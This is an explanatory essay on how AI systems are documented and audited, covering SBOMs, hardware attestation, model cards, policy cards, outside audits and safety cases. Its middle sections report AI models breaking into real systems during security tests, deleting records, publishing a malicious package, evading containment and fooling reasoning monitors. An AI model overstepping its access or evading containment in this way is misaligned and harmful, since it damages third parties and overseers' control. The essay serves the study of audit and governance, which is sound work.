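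Governments have started to agree on what a software bill of materials (SBOM) for an AI system should contain. Guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of all G7 countries and the European Commission (2026) sets out the minimum. ANSSI, France's agency, writes in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the guidance to change as AI develops. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the agencies consider an SBOM "not sufficient" by itself and want companies to connect it to tools that scan for security flaws.

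### Attestation by hardware

The bank's signed list didn't prove that the training data produced the model, or that the model earned its test score. Some processors can provide this proof using a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory neither the rest of the computer nor its owner can read or change. After a program has run there, the processor can use a secret key from its manufacturer to sign an attestation containing hashes of the program, its inputs and its results.

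Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used this method to make the entries in model cards and datasheets verifiable. Their system can attest that

- a dataset has a certain make-up, such as its ratio of women to men
- a given dataset and given settings produced a particular model
- the model has a certain accuracy on a particular test set
- the model gave a particular output for a particular input.

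The last kind would help someone whom the bank had refused a loan. Together with a copy of her application, it would prove which version of the model was used in that decision.

In tests on small models, attestation added at most 0.32% to training time and 0.35% to the time for an accuracy test. The baseline was the same work already running in the sealed area, so these figures exclude any time added by moving the work there. The largest model tested had under 15 million weights, while today's language models have billions.

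Attesting each answer separately was much slower, taking about 30 milliseconds or more. The smallest model needed less than one millisecond to load its input and answer, so its total time rose about fortyfold. Attesting a signing key once and then signing each answer with it is faster. The paper reports the added time as 0.17% to 1.17%, but its measurements in milliseconds work out at 17% to 117%.

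Readers of these attestations have to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever checked the measuring program. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who extracts a processor's secret key can forge attestations. They also stress that an attestation confirms which computation took place but not whether it was the right one. A model that scores well on an unrepresentative test gets a genuine attestation of a misleading score. Duddu and colleagues suggest that trusted organisations certify datasets, which would again rely on human judgement.

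### An audit with secrets on both sides

A developer may not want to give an auditor its model's weights, and the auditor may not want to share the test questions in case the developer trains the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to run the test without either side seeing the other's files. Both sides encrypt their files and send them to the sealed area, where the test runs. Only the overall result comes out, and the attestation goes into a public log. Later, a customer can use the model in another sealed area and receive an attestation that each answer came from the audited model.

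The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They had to compress the model to save memory, and ran it on ordinary processors because the sealed area didn't support graphics cards. In this table, a token is a word or part of a word. The last column is the share of correct answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct answers |
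|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed area | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no sealed area | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics card, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Running in the sealed area cost 2.2 times as much as running on ordinary processors outside it, and about 48 times as much as running on a graphics card. The paper's headline figure is that ordinary processors outside the sealed area cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics card. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics cards with their own sealed areas to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

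The system can also attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, which would solve the problem that Liu and Tsai found. Schnabl and colleagues also treat an audit of the compressed version as a valid approximation of an audit of the original. This is doubtful because the two versions' scores differed by 7.5 percentage points in their own tests, though compression was not the only difference between the setups. An auditor should therefore test the original model if that is the one a customer uses.

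Neither side has to trust the other with its secrets, but both have to trust Amazon, which supplies the hardware. They could repeat the audit on hardware from several companies, so that each reader could rely on whichever company they trusted. But this would make the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one company's hardware could expose them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The invented bank could publish a hash of its weights and then prove that the model with this hash gets 4,560 of 5,000 test loans right. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. Readers would have to trust the mathematics and the software that turns the model's calculations into a proof, but not a hardware manufacturer. They would still need to know that the test loans were suitable and that the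 bank used the same model for its customers.

The main obstacle is computing time. Duddu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that trained a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. A single pass through about 262,000 records of 1,024 attributes each took 72 seconds, including the proof. They add that such methods don't extend efficiently to neural networks. Because the experiment measured training, it is only a rough guide to how long it takes to prove a test score. Schnabl and colleagues say only that proofs of a model's outputs are orders of magnitude slower. Newer methods may be faster, but hardware attestation looks much more practical for a large model.

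### Cards that language models draft

Attestation works for results that a program can compute, but much of a FactSheet is prose. Several groups have tried using language models to write it. *AIGen* (2026) combines facts from development tools with text from a language model to draft bills of materials in SPDX format, although its developers had not yet tried it on real projects.

In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate system on model cards and on data cards, which are similar to datasheets. For each field of a card, the system searches the scientific paper and the Hugging Face page, drafts an answer, and generates further questions about what is missing, for up to ten rounds. The researchers compared its cards with cards people had prepared from the same kinds of sources.

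They report that the system surpasses people at writing data cards, but this result comes from two language models that acted as judges. Six students, working in two groups, also rated a sample of 100 cards. Both groups ranked the human-prepared cards first on every quality. These were the average scores for accuracy, from 1 to 5:

| Raters | Data cards: people | Data cards: AdaQE-CG | Model cards: people | Model cards: AdaQE-CG |
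|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student group 1 | 3.57 | 3.31 | 3.66 | 3.44 |
| Student group 2 | 3.57 | 2.60 | 3.43 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5-nano | 4.18 | 4.24 | 4.11 | 4.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.19 | 4.36 | 4.26 | 4.37 |

The students' ratings deserve more weight. The two groups agreed only moderately, but the two language models agreed even less. These scores also reflect impressions of accuracy rather than counts of true and false statements. Still, the system came second in nearly every comparison the students rated and beat the other automatic methods overall, so it could save time on a first draft.

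The way it fills gaps is more worrying. When the sources don't mention a model's intended uses or limitations, the system can infer them from the cards of up to ten similar models. Hind and colleagues say software can't capture these facts. If a developer never tested an object detector in the dark, for example, a borrowed entry might describe how another detector performs at night. Systems like this should at least mark every borrowed sentence and name the card it came from.

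### Policy Cards

Model cards and FactSheets describe a system, but they don't control what it does. This limit matters more for agents, which can send messages, move money or change records without anyone's approval. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes accompanying an agent with a file of rules that both people and programs can read.

Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a resource and a condition, and whether to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. For example, a shop's agent might be allowed to give refunds of up to $200, required to ask a manager about larger ones, and forbidden to change a customer's bank details. The card also specifies which events to log, how long to keep the logs, and how the rules correspond to standards and laws such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. Anyone who grants an exception must give a reason and a time limit. Each card has a version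 number, so an auditor can compare versions to see which rules changed.

A program called a validator checks each card for mistakes, such as an expiry date before the start date or logs that the company would delete before the next review. It can't assess whether a rule is wise, so it would accept a refund limit of $200,000 as well as one of $200.

Whether the rules have any effect depends on how a company uses the card. If the card is only part of the agent's instructions, the agent may misinterpret a rule or fail to follow it. It is safer to have a separate program check every action against the card and block forbidden ones. Even then, the program can apply only rules about things it can detect. The imaginary fingerprint supplier of 2019 warned against using its service to investigate crimes. It could make that warning a "deny" rule, but a program that receives only a fingerprint has no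 data on why someone sent it.

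## 2023–2026: the dispute over how much a record proves

A FactSheet can be complete and signed and still mislead its readers. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) make the same point in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* about the format they propose for recording how an AI system reached an answer.

One remedy for misleading records is to let outsiders examine models and companies directly. Another is to have developers argue in writing for a conclusion about safety instead of listing facts. Both have drawbacks, and how much either would help depends on how the record misleads readers.

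### Choosing what to report

A supplier can mislead readers without writing anything false if it leaves out the tests that went badly. Outsiders' reports can have gaps too. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, tried out a method for judging risks at several AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly describes the compromises involved. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting the companies' redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also offered a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without public notice.

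METR stands by its conclusions, and it may have needed these terms to get the companies to take part. But if the report doesn't criticize a company on some point, a reader can't tell whether METR found no problem or left something out. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

A record can also be accurate about one model but give a false impression of the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this "portfolio blindness". Besides its main product, a developer may have research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor could correctly find that the main product is well controlled and never see the riskier system the company's own staff use.

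### Tests that didn't match their description

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests them with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a made-up scenario and retrieve secret text. In some of these exercises, built by an outside firm called Irregular, a setup mistake left internet access open even though the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without it.

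*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

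A test report with the entry "simulated network, no internet access" would have been wrong, but an auditor who compared it with the instructions would have found no discrepancy. To discover the mistake, she would have had to try opening an outside website from inside the test environment.

OpenAI reported a similar misconfiguration in outside tests of its own models. In one test, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. In a separate case, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in the company's internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to contain them and compromised some of its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An entry describing those internal tests as isolated could have been true when the engineer wrote it but false by the end of the run.

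Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further incident with a different cause. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own test, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. The description of the test was correct, and the problem was the model's behaviour.

Anthropic also had to correct its record of the incidents. In July, it reported reviewing 141,006 test runs and finding three incidents. In August, while gathering files for an independent investigation by METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

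Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it thought Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, a view that relied heavily on the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models tended to ignore or misread evidence that the internet was real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The July report quoted the models' reasoning accurately enough, but a model's own account of its motives turned out to be weak evidence.

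### Records that go out of date

To see how newer models would behave, Anthropic built a simulated exercise similar to the one in the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation. Even so, someone who judged Mythos 5.1 by the record for Mythos 5 would probably overestimate the danger. With another update, relying on the earlier model's record could lead a buyer to underestimate it.

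A service can also change while the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, which happens, for example, when a developer connects a new tool, relaxes a filter, or sends some users' requests to a different model. The capture-the-flag exercises ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic's released models have. The filters on another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A test result is therefore hard to apply to a product unless the record lists which safeguards were on.

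Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For the invented bank, the accuracy figure of 91.2% would have lapsed on 9 February, when engineers changed the code that prepares applications. Software could have detected this change because the new code would have had a different hash. An assumption such as "the applicants resemble last year's" would be harder to check automatically.

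### Tests that measure something else

Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted area. A statement that Mythos 5 had completed its alignment tests would have been true, but those tests didn't measure how the model would behave in this situation. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, believes this undermines evaluations as evidence.

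Sometimes the fault is in the scoring. Ozturk and Aydiner report an experiment in which a model with 252 million parameters matched 8.0% of the expected answers and one with 642 million matched 8.8%. The scoring program searched each reply for the text of the expected answer, and it turned out to accept accidental matches, as a search for "12" might accept "2012". The researchers no longer had the replies, so they couldn't rescore them. They kept the two percentages as a historical record and dropped any claim that the larger model was better.

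Ozturk and Aydiner deserve credit for publishing this, since they work for the organisation that develops the system. A FactSheet containing only the two percentages would have looked precise.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

In Irregular's exercises, a model without safeguards accidentally had open internet access. Removing safeguards can be reasonable in a sealed test, where the testers want to know everything the model can do, and internet access can be reasonable when the safeguards are on. A reviewer who approved the model's settings and the network separately could easily have missed the danger of combining them.

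Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and a monitoring program missed 1 of every 100 bad runs in its own tests. A developer might multiply these figures and expect undetected misbehaviour once in 100,000 runs. The correct calculation is

P(model misbehaves and monitor misses it) = P(model misbehaves) × P(monitor misses it | model misbehaves),

where the last term is the chance that the monitor misses the misbehaviour that really occurs, which may be much harder to spot than the examples in the monitor's tests. If the monitor misses half of the real cases, undetected misbehaviour happens once in 2,000 runs, 50 times as often as the developer expected.

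Anthropic encountered this problem when it tested new monitors on transcripts of the incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning after the event caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5. During the harmful act, Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and reading that reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

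Brundage and colleagues describe another unsafe combination, in which a company protects its public service well but stores the model's weights carelessly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the service's protections. A system card that accurately reported excellent results for those protections would be of little use against this risk.

### Why auditors want to see inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. With white-box access, she can examine the model's internal calculations and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

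Black-box tests can miss rare failures. To be 95% confident that a service fails less than once in a million requests, an auditor would need about 3 million tests without a single failure, by the formula that the invented bank's auditor used for its training records. Even then, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could fail up to 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of real ones, but an attacker will search for requests that make the service fail. If the developer finds out what the tests are, it can improve the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

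An auditor with access to a model's internals has better ways to search for flaws. She can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output, and use this to construct an attack instead of guessing. Researchers without such access to GPT-4 and Claude 2 found some of their most effective attacks by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor can also train a model a little further to find abilities that don't normally appear in its answers. Research that the paper cites found that training on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures.

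The paper's example of examining a model's internals is a test for sycophancy, the tendency to pander to the user's views. An auditor with black-box access can tell the model that she is conservative in some conversations and liberal in others, then compare the answers. If they match, the model may still pander in conversations she didn't try. With white-box access, she can check whether a program can determine the user's politics from the model's internal state. If it can't, she has stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers in this way. The researchers acknowledge that such methods are imperfect. The program might fail only because it examined the wrong part of the model's internal state.

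Access to widely used training datasets let researchers find hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that earlier checks had overlooked. A datasheet would have missed this material too, because its writers wouldn't have known it was there.

Anthropic's experience supports outside investigation less directly. Its staff found the missing transcripts because they had to collect files for METR, which had not yet examined them. But outside involvement doesn't guarantee a sound test, since an outside firm supplied the faulty exercises.

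### Proposals for auditing the largest developers

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine whole companies, including their models and products, computing hardware, and decision-making. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for all its computing power may be running a model the auditor doesn't know about. The proposal has four levels of assurance.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they might catch |
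|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through a programming interface; limited internal information | Some honest mistakes |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, internal documents, records of decisions; staff in several departments | More mistakes, but probably not fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern | Subtler mistakes and some deception |
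| 4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance as a whole | Active attempts to deceive the auditor |

At the second level, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check whether customers were using the model that had been audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they judged that the two highest levels were not yet feasible.

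The proposal also includes a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise the auditors, and rules to stop companies from choosing whichever auditor is likely to favour them. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers and could gain business if audits became normal, so their argument should be examined carefully, though this interest doesn't make it wrong.

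Some developers now support parts of this programme. In September 2026, OpenAI backed four California bills, including one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. (Illinois had already passed a law requiring annual audits from 2028.) The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

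OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that the access was much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list.

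OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. The list is still a weakness, because an employee who knows about a problem may not want OpenAI to learn that she has contacted an assessor, and without her the assessor may not know what to ask for. Anthropic's agreement with METR appears broader in this respect, because it lets employees share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers only the investigation of the incidents.

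### Cost, secrets and missing directions

Direct access is expensive. An audit at the second level takes months of work by people with rare skills, and time from the company's staff. That may be a small expense for a developer with billions in revenue, but it could exceed everything the hypothetical fingerprint-service maker earns. Brundage and colleagues accept that a cheaper audit makes sense when a mistaken finding would do less harm. Most suppliers of AI services are not frontier developers, and for many of them a FactSheet with a few spot checks may be all that anyone will pay for.

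Companies also worry that an auditor who could copy a model's weights might sell them to a competitor or lose them to a thief. *Black-Box Access* suggests several protections. Auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site. They could run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. Or they could write their tests using a mock model and data, then have the developer run the tests on the real ones. None of these methods is perfect, because some results from an interface could help an attacker reconstruct the weights. The paper also argues that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

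The privacy objection is harder to answer, because the people whose data is exposed are not parties to the contract. The invented bank's auditor compared training records with the original loan files, so she saw the finances of people who had never agreed to it. The Opus 4.7 transcripts may contain some of the user data that the model downloaded. An auditor can be punished for leaking such data under a confidentiality agreement, but the audit still increases the number of people who see it. Sealed hardware would let an auditor run a standard test without seeing the files, but she couldn't use it to interview staff or follow up an unexpected lead.

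Access is also hard to use without records. A first scan of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts left 9.2 million that needed a closer look. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to finish. Anthropic had Claude read them instead. This was probably the only practical choice, but it meant one of the company's models was checking the conduct of others. An outside auditor would want to know how the company had chosen the transcripts and what the search was likely to miss.

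Documents save time in other ways too. An auditor who wants to train a model further needs settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months finding, and without a record of them she would have to find them herself. If she knows which tests the developer has already done, she can try different ones. Even *Black-Box Access*, which argues for direct access, says auditors need documentation too.

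Repeating a test is also less decisive for language models than it was for the bank's loan model. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers sent a language model the same request 1,000 times, at the setting that should make its answers most repeatable, and got 80 different answers. After the researchers changed how the computer grouped its calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical. If an auditor's score differs from the supplier's, the cause may therefore be a false claim or ordinary variation. To tell which, she needs to know the settings and how much the supplier's scores varied from run to run.

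### Does writing things down change what developers do?

Many people who favour documentation hope that it will improve systems as well as describe them. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 studies that contained evidence about their use. They found four ways in which documentation might help:

- readers learn which uses are suitable and what the risks are
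- the people working on a system understand one another better
- developers stop to consider ethical problems
- the organisation gets into better habits, such as testing before launch.

They also found common obstacles. Staff often lack the time or any reward for doing the work well, information doesn't pass easily between departments, and the forms don't fit into the tools and routines that developers already use. A developer who notices an ethical problem may not be able to act on it. For instance, a data scientist filling in a FactSheet may discover and record that a model works poorly for older customers, but the model won't improve unless someone is willing to delay the launch.

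Only 8 of the 37 proposals came with evidence about their use. The other 14 studies came from further searches and expert recommendations. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for their relevance rather than by fixed criteria, so the review is a good guide to what can go right or wrong but not to how often either happens. A convincing test would compare similar teams with and without a documentation requirement and count the faults in what they released.

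*Black-Box Access* suggests that developers will take fewer risks if they know auditors will read about their decisions. This is plausible, but it depends on someone reading the documents and being able to act on them. Professionals interviewed in 2025 described compliance work in which maintaining documents took priority over their quality.

Brundage and colleagues worry that even independent audits could turn into box-ticking. They cite failures in accounting and aviation, where a lack of paperwork was not the main problem. They use Enron and Wirecard, which were both audited, to warn about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients. They also cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where excessive reliance on the company's own certification allowed commercial pressure to override safety concerns.

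In a more recent case, Anthropic's system cards described milder forms of the same behaviour before the 2026 incidents came to light. Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials in a way that Anthropic called reckless. Anthropic had noticed and disclosed the weakness, but Mythos 5 still broke into real systems.

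The cards may still have been useful. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has generally become less common across its released models, which it thinks may be due to changes in training. But the company added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release checks only after the incidents. A serious accident seems to have changed its testing more than the earlier entries in its system cards had.

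### Safety cases

A FactSheet records facts about a system but has no place for an argument that connects them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill many people, such as aviation and nuclear power.

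Suppose a developer wants to run a model without safeguards in a capture-the-flag exercise. An invented and very short safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the exercise will not harm anyone outside the company.
- **First reason:** the model has no route to the internet. As evidence, a program inside the test environment tries to open ten outside websites before each run, and the run starts only if every attempt fails.
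- **Second reason:** an alarm stops the model if a connection opens during the run. As evidence, engineers opened a connection on purpose 20 times, and the alarm worked every time.
- **Assumption:** the model cannot switch off the alarm.

A reviewer can challenge each part. She may ask for more trials because, by the same formula as before, 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with an alarm that fails up to 14% of the time. She may also question the assumption, since OpenAI's models have already got around controls meant to contain them. The FactSheet entry "simulated network, no internet access" would have given her much less to challenge.

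OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that developers can soon make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

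In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. Results from these tests could support a claim that a model can't escape, and they are better evidence than a description of the network. But given what OpenAI wrote in September, its first safety cases may not be as rigorous as those in aviation.

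Safety cases would help with some misleading records more than others.

| Problem | How a safety case helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | A missing test may leave a visible gap in the argument | The developer can leave out a bad result that nobody expects to see |
| Wrong test conditions | The developer has to give evidence for the conditions | Nobody may think to question a condition that seems obvious |
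| Changes since the test | The argument can list the versions and settings it depends on | Someone has to notice the change and reopen the case |
| A test that measures something else | The developer has to explain why the result supports the claim | The explanation can be plausible and mistaken |
| An unsafe combination of safe parts | The claim concerns the whole system in its setting | The developer may overlook how the parts affect each other |

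The improvement is probably greatest for poorly chosen tests and unsafe combinations, because a list of facts doesn't require anyone to explain what a test result means for the whole system. It is smallest for selective reporting, because the developer still chooses the evidence, and someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may not look hard for signs that it isn't.

An outside auditor could make up for part of this. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors the unredacted safety case at the second level of assurance and above. The auditor could then begin with the assumptions that would do the most damage if wrong. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, she might first try to open an outside website herself.
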